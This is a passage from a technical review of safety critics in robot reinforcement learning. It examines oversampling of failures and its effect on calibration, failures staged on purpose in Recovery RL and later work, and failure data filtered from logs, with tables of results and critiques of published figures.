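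Each training batch draws 20% of its samples from the safe buffer and 80% from the unsafe one. A batch of 256 has 51 safe samples and 205 unsafe ones, however rarely the robot now falls. Storing unsafe samples separately also keeps failures for longer. If one step in a thousand is unsafe, a single buffer of a million transitions discards each failure after a million steps, whereas an unsafe buffer with room for 100,000 takes 100 million steps to fill.

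The loss that the critic minimises is a weighted sum of four terms:

- A classification loss (weight 1) penalises wrong predictions. An unsafe sample counts for 0.95 to the power n, where n is the number of steps until the violation, because the label is less reliable when the violation is further off.
- A consistency loss (weight 0.5) discourages sudden changes in the safety value. On safe samples, the value may fall in one step by at most half its margin above a cutoff of 0.5.
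- A smoothness penalty (weight 0.0001) limits how sharply the output changes with the input.
- Weight decay (0.00001) keeps the network's parameters small.

For unsafe samples, the formula for the consistency loss does not match the text, which says the value should decrease from one step to the next. The printed formula requires a decrease only when the critic has wrongly rated the state above the cutoff. When the value is below the cutoff, the formula allows it to rise by up to half its distance from the cutoff.

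Stored labels can also go out of date. A label of 0 means that the robot fell within H steps under the policy it had then. A later policy might recover from the same stumble, but the state keeps its old label in the unsafe buffer. The labels in intrinsic fear have the same problem. A bootstrapped critic avoids part of it, because its target uses the current policy's next action and the stored transition is still an accurate record of one step.

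At run time, five copies of the critic each predict safety, and the program uses the two lowest predictions. If the predicted safety is too low, the program uses the critic's gradient to estimate the smallest sufficient change to the robot's action, then makes that change. Ju and colleagues tested this with random noise in the actions and with sudden pushes, on flat and uneven ground. Their robot completed more episodes than either a robot trained with a standard algorithm or one with a conventional one-step safety filter.

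Ju and colleagues never trained the critic from a single buffer or with another ratio, so these results don't show whether the buffers or the 80% share helped, hurt or made no difference. They did vary the horizon, and found 25 steps (half a second) the best compromise. They also compared a critic that takes the state and action as input with one that takes only the state.

*Real-DRL* includes the kind of test that is missing elsewhere, a comparison that isolates the effect of sampling. Two agents learned on a cart-pole system with deliberately imbalanced data, one using a sampling scheme that raises the share of safety-relevant experience and the other using a single buffer. After both had converged, the first was clearly safer in rare corner cases. The evidence is mainly plots of the system's motion on this one benchmark.

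### What oversampling does to the numbers

Drawing failures more often solves the problem of batches that contain none, but the critic's output then no longer matches the true risk. Suppose failures make up 0.1% of the data but 50% of each training batch, so each failure counts 999 times as much as a safe example. If a state and action appear together 1,000 times in the data, with 9 failures, the true risk is 0.9%. In the training batches, those 9 failures weigh as much as 8,991 safe examples, compared with 991 actual safe examples, so the critic learns a risk of about 90%.

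Odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence, give the general rule:

true odds = output odds × (natural odds of unsafe ÷ training odds of unsafe)

The table applies it to data in which 0.1% of examples are unsafe.

| Critic's output | True risk, 50% unsafe in training | True risk, 80% unsafe in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10% | 0.025% |
| 0.9 | 0.89% | 0.22% |
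| 0.99 | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 20% |

To block actions with a true risk above 10%, an engineer would have to set the threshold at about 0.991 for the 50% column. A threshold of 0.1 would block every action with a true risk above about 0.01%, and the agent might hardly move. The correction also changes during training. If the policy improves until only 0.01% of the data are unsafe, and the batches stay at 50% unsafe, an output of 0.9 means a true risk of 0.09%.

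The correction is needed when the same state and action can lead to either a failure or a safe outcome. If an action always leads to a crash, copying its records leaves the failure rate at 100%, and if it never does, there are no failures to copy. Outcomes can differ because the environment is random, the policy's later choices vary, or the critic's input leaves out something relevant, such as how slippery the floor is.

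How the program selects transitions also matters for a bootstrapped critic. In the recursion for Q_risk, c is the cost of the current state, so a program that oversamples transitions with c = 1 selects on the critic's input. For any given state and action, the next states still appear in their natural proportions, and no correction is needed. Selecting transitions because the next state was unsafe, or because the episode ended badly, distorts those proportions. *Replay For Safety* (2021) does this deliberately, choosing which experiences to replay so that the learner sees a different distribution of rewards and next states and ends up with a safer policy.

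Ju and colleagues' critic needs the correction. Each sample enters a buffer according to its label, and the simulator randomises the robot's physical properties, delays and pushes, so the same state and action may lead to a fall in one run and not in another. They write that the unsafe buffer helps keep the critic calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often falls occur, but they describe no correction. If 0.1% of states were naturally unsafe, their cutoff of 0.5 would correspond to a true risk of about 0.025%.

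One of their results is consistent with the critic overstating risk. On flat ground, their critic warned of falls 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 steps for a fall predictor from earlier work. With a horizon of 25, a state 30 steps before a fall is labeled safe, so many of these warnings came in states with that label. The pessimistic vote may also explain this. The same comparison lists an accuracy of 62%, with 8% of falls missed and 7% false alarms. Those error rates imply an accuracy above 90%, so the figures cannot all follow their stated definitions.

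Outside reinforcement learning, the evidence on resampling is fairly consistent. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews work on SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. One logistic regression study it covers found that SMOTE and simple resampling both made the models strongly overestimate probabilities, and that shifting the decision threshold improved the balance between missed cases and false alarms as much as resampling did. Another study developed 1,566 models on health databases and found that resampling generally did not improve their ranking of patients by risk.

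A neural critic learns from small batches, which may contain no failures unless failures are oversampled. It makes sense to oversample during training and correct the critic's output afterwards. The correction doesn't change the ranking of actions, so a program that only picks the least risky of several candidates can skip it, but a program that compares the output to a fixed threshold needs it.

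Another way to correct the output is to fit a curve that maps it to observed frequencies. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) shows that Platt's scaling, a popular way to do this, can fail when the model was trained on only some of the common-class examples. The method may be appropriate only if it would also have calibrated a model trained on all the data.

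### Filtering out the easy cases in stages

A program can discard easily recognised safe examples instead of copying failures. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in three stages in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*. They used data from well-trained agents in two simulated tasks, one in which a lunar lander has to touch down safely and one in which a two-legged walker has to cross obstacles without falling. The lander data contain 12,600 ordinary samples for each critical one, and the walker data contain 15,600.

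1. A network scores samples in pairs, and training pushes the critical sample's score above the ordinary one's. The program then discards every sample below a cutoff as clearly harmless. Bai and colleagues call this stage unsupervised, although the loss needs to know which sample in each pair is critical.
2. A classifier trains on all the critical samples and on the ordinary ones that the first stage failed to discard. One branch of the network sees balanced batches and the other sees random ones, and the program mixes their features.
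3. The program adjusts the classifier's last layers by Q-learning, with a reward of 1 for the critical event. It uses only episodes that ended in that event, so ordinary samples no longer dominate the updates.

Recall is the share of critical samples that a model identifies, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The paper gives recall and the share of ordinary samples correctly dismissed at each stage, but shows precision only as curves. The last two columns below follow from those two rates if the test data are as imbalanced as the training data.

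| Task and stage | Recall | Ordinary samples dismissed | False alarms per critical sample | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, 1 | 99.27% | 95.02% | 627 | 0.16% |
| Lander, 2 | 99.13% | 98.41% | 200 | 0.49% |
| Lander, 3 | 99.18% | 99.06% | 118 | 0.83% |
| Walker, 1 | 87.60% | 79.35% | 3,221 | 0.03% |
| Walker, 2 | 90.12% | 88.72% | 1,760 | 0.05% |
| Walker, 3 | 93.09% | 91.66% | 1,301 | 0.07% |

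The stages clearly help, cutting the lander's false alarms to less than a fifth of their first-stage number. But at these cutoffs more than 99% of alarms are false, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of high precision and recall. Precision may be much better at a lower recall. The paper also reports an area under the curve (AUC), a summary over all cutoffs, of 0.72 for the walker's final stage. The usual AUC is for a curve of recall against the false-alarm rate, and such a curve through the walker's figures would have an area of at least 0.85. The 0.72 must therefore describe something else, perhaps a precision–recall curve or only the samples that passed the first stage.

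The third stage is also an extreme case of selecting data by outcome. If a state leads to a crash once in a thousand times, the program keeps that one episode and drops the other 999. The critic then trains only on the crash and greatly overestimates the state's danger. Bai and colleagues describe no correction for this and don't report checking the probabilities, although this stage is meant to produce accurate ones.

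### Borrowing costs from neighbours

Where data are scarce, a program can also estimate a training target from similar cases. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) does this for a safety critic that predicts total future cost. After each update, the program ranks the state–action pairs in the batch by uncertainty, estimated from how strongly each pair would move the critic's parameters. For each of the most uncertain pairs, it finds the nearest low-uncertainty pairs and averages their costs, giving closer ones more weight. It then trains the critic towards this average, with a penalty if the critic's output moves too far from its previous value.

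The wheeled robot from the first section shows the risk of averaging over neighbours. It is 30 centimetres from a wall and braking as hard as it can, but at 1.6 metres per second it needs 32 centimetres to stop, so it will hit the wall. Suppose this case is uncertain, and its confident neighbours at the same distance are 1.0 and 1.4 metres per second, where the robot stops in time (cost 0), and 2.0, where it does not (cost 1). Weighting these costs by closeness gives a target of 0.27, although the collision is certain. Averaging blurs the critic at the constraint boundary, and because safe neighbours are far more common, the critic will often underestimate the danger.

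The formula raises a further doubt because it uses the same symbol for the neighbours' costs as for the cost recorded at a single step. Taken literally, it gives even the neighbour at 2.0 metres per second a cost of 0, because that neighbour has not yet touched the wall, and the target for the doomed robot would be 0.

The experiments compare the method with and without this step on six simulated tasks. The table gives the average cost per episode during training (five runs) and in ten test episodes afterwards.

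| Task | Cost budget | Training, without | Training, with | Test, without | Test, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 2.60 | 0.70 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 5.44 | 5.05 | 26.30 | 20.20 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 6.37 | 6.01 | 22.20 | 15.90 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 8.02 | 6.32 | 24.00 | 13.60 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 3.34 | 3.20 | 2.97 | 2.45 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

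The cost was lower with the step in every row, which is some evidence that it helps. But most of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs, and on HalfCheetah the training reward fell from 6.64 to 3.76. In testing, the full method still exceeded the budget on four of the six tasks. The paper's reported reduction in violations of about 40% is relative to an agent with no safety mechanism. On CarButton1, the source of that figure, an ordinary safety critic had a slightly lower training cost (5.96) than the full method.

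Interpolated targets are also harder to correct afterwards than copied failures. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested resampling on five datasets with tree-based models and found that the odds formula corrected the probabilities after undersampling but not after SMOTE. SMOTE changes the distribution of examples within the rare class as well as the frequency of that class. Bethell and colleagues use a different technique to interpolate costs, but it also adds points that no one observed.

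### No new kinds of failure

Suppose a walking robot's unsafe buffer holds 1,000 samples. With a horizon of 25 steps, each fall contributes up to 25 samples, so the buffer may represent only 40 falls. At 205 unsafe samples per batch, 10,000 updates train the critic on each sample about 2,050 times. It can memorise those falls instead of learning what they have in common. Bai and colleagues note the same danger for oversampling in general.

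If all 40 of a robot's recorded falls were forward, the critic has no example of a backward fall, and replaying the recorded falls more often will not supply one. Filtering out easy safe cases does not add one either. Interpolation produces points between recorded cases, so it cannot produce a kind of failure that lies outside them. Restarting episodes from recorded danger states produces new data, but it requires a simulator that can return the robot to those states, and the episodes begin only from places where the robot has already failed.

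## Violations staged on purpose in Recovery RL

If a robot has only been recorded falling forward, someone can push it over backward a few times and record those falls. Staging failures adds new kinds of failure to the data, which replay cannot do, and lets a person choose where and how hard the robot fails. The safety critic can then train on the recordings before the agent takes its first action.

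Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2020) is the standard example of staging violations on purpose, and researchers still use it as a baseline. It has three learned parts: a task policy that only pursues reward, a safety critic, and a recovery policy that takes over when the critic's estimate of risk is too high. The staged data train the critic and the recovery policy.

### Crashing into the nearest obstacle

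Six of the tasks are simulated. In Navigation 1, Navigation 2 and Maze, a point has to reach a goal on a flat map without hitting obstacles or walls. Image Maze is a shorter maze in which the agent sees only camera images. In Object Extraction, a gripper has to lift a red block without toppling any blocks, and a harder version adds a second arm that moves back and forth through the workspace. The seventh task uses a physical robot. The da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot, has to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles.

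For the navigation tasks and the physical robot, the team started the agent in many places and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. For the block tasks, a simple controller guided the gripper towards the red block. Once the gripper was close enough to topple something, the program added random noise to its movements. Tilting a block by 15 degrees or more counted as a violation.

These demonstrations don't need to show the task being done. A point robot driving into a wall from a random position doesn't show how to reach the goal, but the safety critic doesn't need that information. For the block tasks, the team recorded a separate set of 1,000 transitions in which the gripper lifted the red block, and used it only to pretrain the task policy's reward critic.

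| Task | Staged transitions | Violating states | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Image Maze | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Object Extraction, moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| da Vinci robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

In every task the share of violating states is higher than the 1% that Yang and colleagues' baseline rarely reached late in training.

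The two ways of staging violations produce different data. An agent that heads for the nearest wall nearly always hits it, so the records from beside a wall contain few moves away from it. Noise near the blocks topples some of them and leaves others standing. This gives the critic examples of both outcomes from similar starting points, which it needs to learn the constraint boundary.

The missing moves matter less in Navigation 1 and 2 because the simulated point has no momentum. Its controls change its position directly, so it can turn back even when right beside an obstacle, and the constraint boundary is almost at the obstacle's edge. For the wheeled robot in the first section, someone would have to stage attempts to brake as well as crashes.

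### How the algorithm uses the staged data

Recovery RL first updates the critic 10,000 times on batches of staged transitions, using the recursion for Q_risk. It trains two copies of the critic and uses the higher of their estimates, which makes the method more cautious.

The recovery policy has two versions, and both also train on the staged data. The model-free version is a neural network that learns to output the action with the lowest Q_risk. The model-based version learns a dynamics model, uses it to simulate hundreds of possible action sequences, and picks one with a low total Q_risk.

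Online learning then begins. From here on, the recovery policy replaces every proposed action whose Q_risk is above the threshold ε.

The program records each step twice. Suppose a wall is just to the agent's right and the task policy proposes a step to the right. The critic's estimate is above the threshold, so the recovery policy steps left instead. For the critic and the recovery policy, the program stores the actual step to the left with a cost of 0. For the task policy, it stores the same outcome but relabels the action as "right".

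Relabelling teaches the task policy that proposing "right" next to this wall moves the agent left, so it can look for a more useful action. If the program stored the executed action instead, the task policy would get no feedback on its proposal and might keep making it. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed relabelling in Object Extraction, the agent rarely completed the task. But the critic must never train on the relabelled records, because they would pair a step into the wall with a safe outcome.

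The critic's buffer starts with the staged data. Online learning adds the agent's own transitions, including any new violations, and keeps updating the critic, the task policy and the recovery policy. The critic estimates the risk of the two policies combined, so a high value means that the agent will probably commit a violation even though the recovery policy can step in.

In Maze, where γ is 0.5 and ε is 0.15, an inevitable collision triggers the recovery policy from two steps away (0.5² = 0.25) but not from three (0.5³ = 0.125). The same calculation gives two to eight steps across all seven tasks, and five for the da Vinci robot. The staged data therefore only have to cover the last few steps before a violation. A larger γ would give earlier warnings, but in the navigation tasks a γ that was too large spread high values over so much of the map that safe states were hard to tell from unsafe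 ones.

### Results in simulation and on a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues ran each algorithm with 10 random seeds on each simulated task and 3 on the physical robot. They compared Recovery RL with an algorithm that ignores the constraint and with five earlier safe methods. One of the five subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. The other four, including Srinivasan and colleagues' method, use a safety critic to restrain a single policy, without a separate recovery policy.

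The main measure is the ratio of successes to violations during online training, with 1 added to each count to avoid division by zero. In simulation, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times better than the next best method. On the da Vinci robot, where it was compared only with the unconstrained algorithm and one of the critic-based methods, it scored 3 times better.

The ratio exaggerates small differences when violations are rare. An agent with 100 successes and no violations scores 101, but a single violation cuts the score to about 50. The ratio also leaves out the staged violations, although the robot committed those too.

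In the block tasks, Recovery RL clearly beat the earlier methods with a model-based recovery policy but did much worse with a model-free one. In the task with the moving arm, it had fewer successes than the next best method, although it was among the safest.

The paper's supplement reports the share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was already in control. In those cases, the critic detected the danger but the agent violated the constraint anyway. In the rest, the critic missed the danger.

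| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Image Maze | 72% | 58% |
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Object Extraction, moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| da Vinci robot | 0% | not tested |

In Maze and Object Extraction, the critic usually detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy failed to escape. One would expect this from data that mostly show transitions into danger. On the physical robot, the critic missed the danger every time, even with a threshold of only 0.05. That critic used small camera images and had the fewest staged transitions of any task. Either could explain the misses, and the experiments do not separate them.

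### What the staged data contributed

The comparison with earlier methods shows that a separate recovery policy uses the staged data better than a single restrained policy does. It does not measure the value of the data itself, because every method with a critic received the same data. Only the unconstrained algorithm and the fixed penalty had no staged data, and they also differ from Recovery RL in other ways.

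Thananjeyan and colleagues tested how much the staged data mattered by removing parts of the method in Object Extraction. Without pretraining on the staged data, Recovery RL did much worse. When they kept the pretraining but stopped updating the critic and the recovery policy during online learning, performance fell much less. So in this task, the staged failures contained most of what the two networks needed to learn about danger. That makes sense, because a learning agent's most likely mistake is to knock over a block as it reaches for the red one, and the team staged that mistake. The result might not hold in tasks where the agent fails in ways that nobody thought to stage.

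The team also varied the amount of staged data. Recovery RL still did well with 1,000 transitions instead of 20,000, and got significantly worse only with fewer than 1,000. If the smaller set had the same share of violations as the full one, it contained only about 18 violating states.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that 18 failures are enough to train a critic, because the agent kept learning from its own violations and the team did not test a small staged set without online updates. They also varied only the total number of transitions, so the test cannot show whether 1,000 transitions with many varied failures would do better than 20,000 with few. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025), which also uses demonstrations that violate constraints on purpose, found that the balance between violations and imperfect attempts at the task matters for later learning.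 It was easy to generate plenty of data but hard to balance it well.

The staged failures also become a smaller share of the buffer as the agent adds its own experience. In Object Extraction, the buffer holds 100,000 transitions. If the agent added 80,000 safe transitions to fill it, the share of violating states would fall from 1.8% to about 0.4%. The safety critic trains on batches of 1,000, so only about 3% of batches would then contain no violations. With batches of 256, about 39% would contain none.

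### Someone has to know how the system fails

A person can stage a failure only if they know that it can happen and can cause it without much damage. Both conditions held for Recovery RL, since the obstacles were in plain view and a simulated crash damages nothing. The da Vinci robot is a harder case because Thananjeyan and colleagues chose it partly for being expensive and having delicate arms. Even so, its staged data include 649 violating states. The team also had to train a separate network to detect collisions from the robot's sensor readings and joint positions. In a second experiment on the same robot, the obstacle was an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace, where a violation damages nothing.

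Nobody can crash a passenger car a few hundred times to train its critic, or stage a failure they haven't imagined. *SafeFall* (2025) addresses the second problem by starting from failures that have already happened. Engineers identified six causes of failure, such as sensor drift and slipping feet, in experiments on a physical humanoid robot, then reproduced them in simulation, one to three at a time, in 81,920 recorded trajectories. Any cause that never appeared on the physical robot would be missing from this data.

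The failures a person thinks to stage may also differ from the mistakes a policy makes. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) tests a failure detector on both kinds. In one dataset, people steered a robot by remote control through ten household and industrial tasks and staged several types of anomaly in each. The other contains a trained policy's failures on a soldering task. These had less variety than the staged failures, because nobody could control what the policy did, but they were closer to what happens in real use.

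Adding noise to a policy's actions is a compromise between the two. The policy fails more often, but the failures start from its own behaviour. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, trained a policy on demonstrations and then added noise to its actions in simulation, so that the failures would resemble those it was likely to have during online learning. They collected 20,000 to 200,000 transitions per task this way.

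### Staged failures on newer robots

Li and colleagues staged the failures on a physical robot arm by remote control. The three tasks were to push a fragile object around a wall, to push an object past a moving obstacle, and to kick a ball that must not roll out of bounds. An operator steered the arm into states where it would probably fail on its own. The team also recorded demonstrations of each task and of recovery from near-failures. Each of the three kinds of data took 10 to 20 minutes to collect, or 30 to 60 minutes per task, with 40 to 80 trajectories.

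Collecting these violations takes little effort, but the effort needed varies between projects. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports that an earlier project needed about 2,000 trajectories, or roughly two hours on the robot, to train a failure classifier.

The recovery demonstrations show how to get out of danger, which Recovery RL's navigation data does not. Li and colleagues also stopped updating the recovery policy once online learning began, because they had too little failure data to improve it safely. They found that keeping it fixed made exploration safer.

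Recovery RL had 73% fewer failures than an unprotected baseline on the physical robot, and 44% fewer on average in simulation. The baseline had neither a critic nor a recovery policy, so these reductions can't be attributed to the staged data alone.

A more specific test replaced their critic with the one from Recovery RL. Their own critic uses a learned dynamics model to simulate the next few steps and adds up the predicted costs. The table shows the average number of episodes that ended in failure during a million steps of online learning in simulation.

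| Task | Li and colleagues' critic | Recovery RL's critic | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push within bounds | 951 ± 52 | 1,251 ± 293 | 32% |
| Football within bounds | 879 ± 121 | 1,687 ± 131 | 92% |
| Push a fragile object | 3,393 ± 43 | 4,234 ± 57 | 25% |
| Push past a vase | 1,915 ± 711 | 2,175 ± 128 | 14% |

The older critic did worse in all four tasks, but the difference was clear only in the football and fragile-object tasks. In the other two, results varied between runs by about as much as the critics differed, or more. Even with the better critic, the agent failed hundreds or thousands of times. *Bresa* (2025) describes a similar result for a robot in a maze. Its staged set was larger than any in Recovery RL, with 6,034 violations among 50,000 transitions from random movements in five areas of the maze. Even in the best three runs, the agent violated the constraint an average of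 148 times in 500 training episodes, compared with 261 for the baseline.

One reason for the remaining failures is that a critic can be wrong about situations nobody staged. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) measured this for critics trained on demonstrated failures in three robot tasks: pulling the middle block out of a stack, carrying a nut to a peg, and plugging in a USB connector with a physical arm. They tested the critics under familiar conditions and again after changing the scene, for example by adding distracting objects or rearranging cables. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe trajectories the critic catches and the share of safe ones it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

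| Task | Ordinary critic, familiar | Ordinary critic, changed | SEVI, familiar | SEVI, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Nut | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| USB | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The ordinary critic was barely better than guessing on the nut task even before the scene changed. The robot can fail while gripping, carrying or inserting the nut, so the demonstrations have to cover more kinds of failure.

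SEVI's critic estimates both the risk and its own uncertainty, and the recovery policy takes over when either is too high. To check that the uncertainty reflects a lack of data, Shithil and Liu collected 200 trajectories from one region where the USB task tends to fail. They trained the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of these trajectories, and its uncertainty on 50 other trajectories fell with each increase.

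During three hours of learning on the physical arm, the task policy on its own had 56 unsafe events on average. Adding an ordinary critic and a recovery policy reduced this to 35. SEVI had 32 when the recovery policy responded only to risk, and 15 when it also responded to uncertainty. Most of the improvement over the ordinary critic therefore came from treating unfamiliar situations as dangerous.

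*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports a similar result in the block-stacking game Jenga, using a robot arm trained on 720 trajectories, 90 of which were failures. A safety filter that did not account for uncertainty treated unfamiliar actions as safe, and the tower collapsed. The four-state chain in the first section showed the same error, a low estimate of risk at the edge of the data.

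How the program uses the failures also matters. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) compared several ways of training a robot on collisions, which came from a trained policy in a simulator and were not staged. The robot became safer when the learning method treated the collisions as failures, and merely adding them to the training data did not explain the improvement. Collisions made up only 1.5% of the samples in the critic's updates, so that the robot would not become too cautious. Recovery RL similarly keeps failures separate, using its staged violations to train the critic and the recovery policy but not the task policy.

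According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), most robot datasets are strongly biased towards successful demonstrations, and researchers often discard failures and near-failures or label them only coarsely.

Even a recorded failure may be too short to be useful. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), an operator stopped a robot whenever an attempt was going wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames, about two seconds, came after the failure began. A detector trained on at most 14 such failures per task scored 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors trained on equally few attempts from a simulator scored between 0.86 and 1.00. The researchers concluded that the real-robot scores were lower because the recordings showed too little of each failure, not because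 there were too few failures. The simulated attempts came from a different robot policy, which may also have affected the scores. A person who stages a harmless failure can let it run to the end.

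## Failures taken from logs

An engineer who cannot stage failures may still have recordings of some. A safety critic can train on offline data, meaning transitions recorded before the agent began learning, without causing new violations. The engineer can't choose what happened in the log, only which parts of it to use. Two methods that build on Recovery RL select these parts in almost opposite ways because they use the data for different purposes.

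### The last hundred steps before a violation

Half of Zhang and colleagues' log came from an ordinary agent and half from random actions. In most offline learning, a log from a bad policy tends to produce a bad result. Zhang and colleagues point out that training a safety critic requires a wide range of unsafe trajectories, so a bad policy is a useful source of data. They also freeze the critic and the recovery policy once online learning begins, so both networks learn about danger only from the log.

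They then kept only the 100 transitions before each violation, an idea they took from work on testing autonomous vehicles. This filter raises the share of unsafe examples. Suppose a million-step run contains 1,642 violations, the number the ordinary agent committed in their simplest environment. Unsafe transitions make up 0.16% of that run, and about two thirds of random batches of 256 contain none. After filtering, at most 164,200 transitions remain, at least 1% of them are unsafe, and only about 8% of batches contain none.

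The discount factor determines whether the discarded steps mattered. With γ = 0.95, a state 100 steps before a certain violation has a value of about 0.006, so the critic would learn little from earlier steps except to output roughly zero. With γ = 0.99, the value is 0.37, and the cut removes steps that still carry substantial risk.

The filter also removes most of the evidence that an agent can escape danger, because every segment it keeps ends in a violation. If a robot brakes just in time, that near miss stays in the data only if the robot crashes into something else within the next 100 steps. This happens often in these environments, because the ordinary agent's violation rate was above 50% in four of the five. In a log with rare failures, the filter would leave almost no successful escapes.

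Zhang and colleagues' training method partly makes up for this. The critic learns only from recorded actions, but the recovery policy may try actions that are not in the log. They reason that an unknown action is better than one known to end badly. A version that restricted the recovery policy to recorded actions was unsafe, because in some states the log contained no safe action to copy.

Like other filters that select data by outcome, this one overstates risk when outcomes are random. Zhang and colleagues' proofs do not account for randomness. The problem is small in a nearly deterministic simulator, but it might not be on a real road. Such a filter also needs a rule for which endings count as failures. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a positive safety cost or a physical failure as a violation, but not an episode that merely ran out of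 time.

The table compares the number of violations during online training, and the reward that the finished policy earned.

| Environment | Violations, ordinary agent | Violations, Recovery RL | Violations, Zhang and colleagues | Reward, Recovery RL | Reward, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static hazard | 1,642 | 311 | 119 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Moving hazard | 3,330 | 92 | 86 | 7.5 | 20.8 |
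| Point robot, goal | 12,375 | 408 | 236 | 1.2 | 14.1 |
| Car, goal | 14,850 | 1,006 | 786 | 1.8 | 15.4 |
| Four-legged robot, goal | 31,450 | 546 | 706 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The new method had fewer violations than Recovery RL in four of the five environments, although the margin was small with the moving hazard, and it earned far more reward in three. The violation totals exclude those that occurred while collecting the log. Half of the log came from the same ordinary algorithm as the first column of figures, so collecting a buffer from the point robot's task may already have caused thousands of violations, and the random half caused more. The experiments do not test the log without the 100-step filter.

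In a second test, Zhang and colleagues attached the frozen critic and recovery policy to a finished agent that had never trained with them. On the point robot's task, the ordinary agent's violation rate fell from 75% to zero, and its reward fell from 12.6 to 10.6. The test was favourable to the critic because an agent of the same kind had supplied half of the failures in its log.

### Trajectories that went wrong and still reached the goal

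In *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024) train a robot arm to move its gripper or an object to a target without entering a region around an obstacle. Their recovery policy has to steer the arm around the obstacle and on to the target, so they needed a log that shows this movement, which recordings that stop at the crash do not.

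Their filter keeps only trajectories that entered the forbidden region, came out again and succeeded, although their introduction describes it as removing unsafe trajectories. According to the method section, it first discards every trajectory that never reached the target, which removes most of the random data, and then those that never incurred any cost, because they don't help to train a recovery policy. The data can include trajectories that recover from a violation because a violation doesn't end the episode here, and because the forbidden region includes a margin around the obstacle, so an arm can be inside it without touching anything. In Zhang and colleagues' environments every violation ends the episode, so their logs can't contain a recovery.

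The critic's equation gives every unsafe state a value of 1, so an action that leaves the unsafe region is rated no better than one that goes deeper. Cao and colleagues therefore change the cost of the last unsafe step before each exit from 1 to 0. A trajectory with costs 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, and the critic can now learn that the exit is a good action. However, if the arm enters the unsafe region for only one step, the change erases the violation from the data, because the costs go from 0, 1, 0 to 0, 0, 0.

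The method was tested on four simulated tasks, with logs that mixed a trained expert's data with random data in different proportions. On average it succeeded in 73% of attempts with a cost of 1.2 per episode. Among the four earlier methods, the best success rate was 65% and the lowest cost was 2.0. In the pick-and-place task, the new method's cost rose from 0.87 with expert data alone to 2.5 when 90% of the data were random, which exceeded the limit of 1.5.

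These results are weak evidence about the filter itself, since Cao and colleagues report no run without it. The switching rule is also unclear. As printed, the recovery policy takes over when the critic's output exceeds the constraint limit, but the critic's equation never gives a value above 1. With the limit of 1.5, the recovery policy would never act, so the program presumably uses another threshold.

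### A few bad examples and a large unlabelled pile

Both of those filters need a cost for every step, which many logs lack. For example, a company might have a large collection of recorded drives and a handful set aside because the driver ran a red light. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) study this situation in *OSIL*, using a small set of trajectories marked as undesirable and a large unlabelled set in which some trajectories are much more dangerous than others. Neither set has costs or rewards, but they assume that all the trajectories in both perform the task well.

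Training has three parts, which run together:

1. A cost model gives each state and action a number between 0 and 1. The program draws a five-step piece of a marked trajectory and a five-step piece of an unlabelled one, adds up the model's costs over each, and trains the model to give the marked piece the higher total. If the totals are 3 and 1, the model's implied probability that the marked piece is worse is e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%. A further term in the loss gives neighbouring steps similar internal representations.
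2. A safety critic learns the discounted sum of these costs by bootstrapping on the unlabelled set.
3. The policy imitates the unlabelled set, with a penalty for actions that the critic rates as costly.

Most steps in a bad drive are ordinary driving, so labelling the whole trajectory unsafe mislabels most of its steps. Comparing marked pieces with unlabelled ones still works on average, because ordinary steps appear in both sets and training raises their estimated cost about as often as it lowers it. Steps that appear more often in the marked set end up with higher estimated costs. An unlabelled piece may be just as dangerous as the marked one it is compared with, but Burnwal and colleagues accept this because unlabelled trajectories have lower costs on average.

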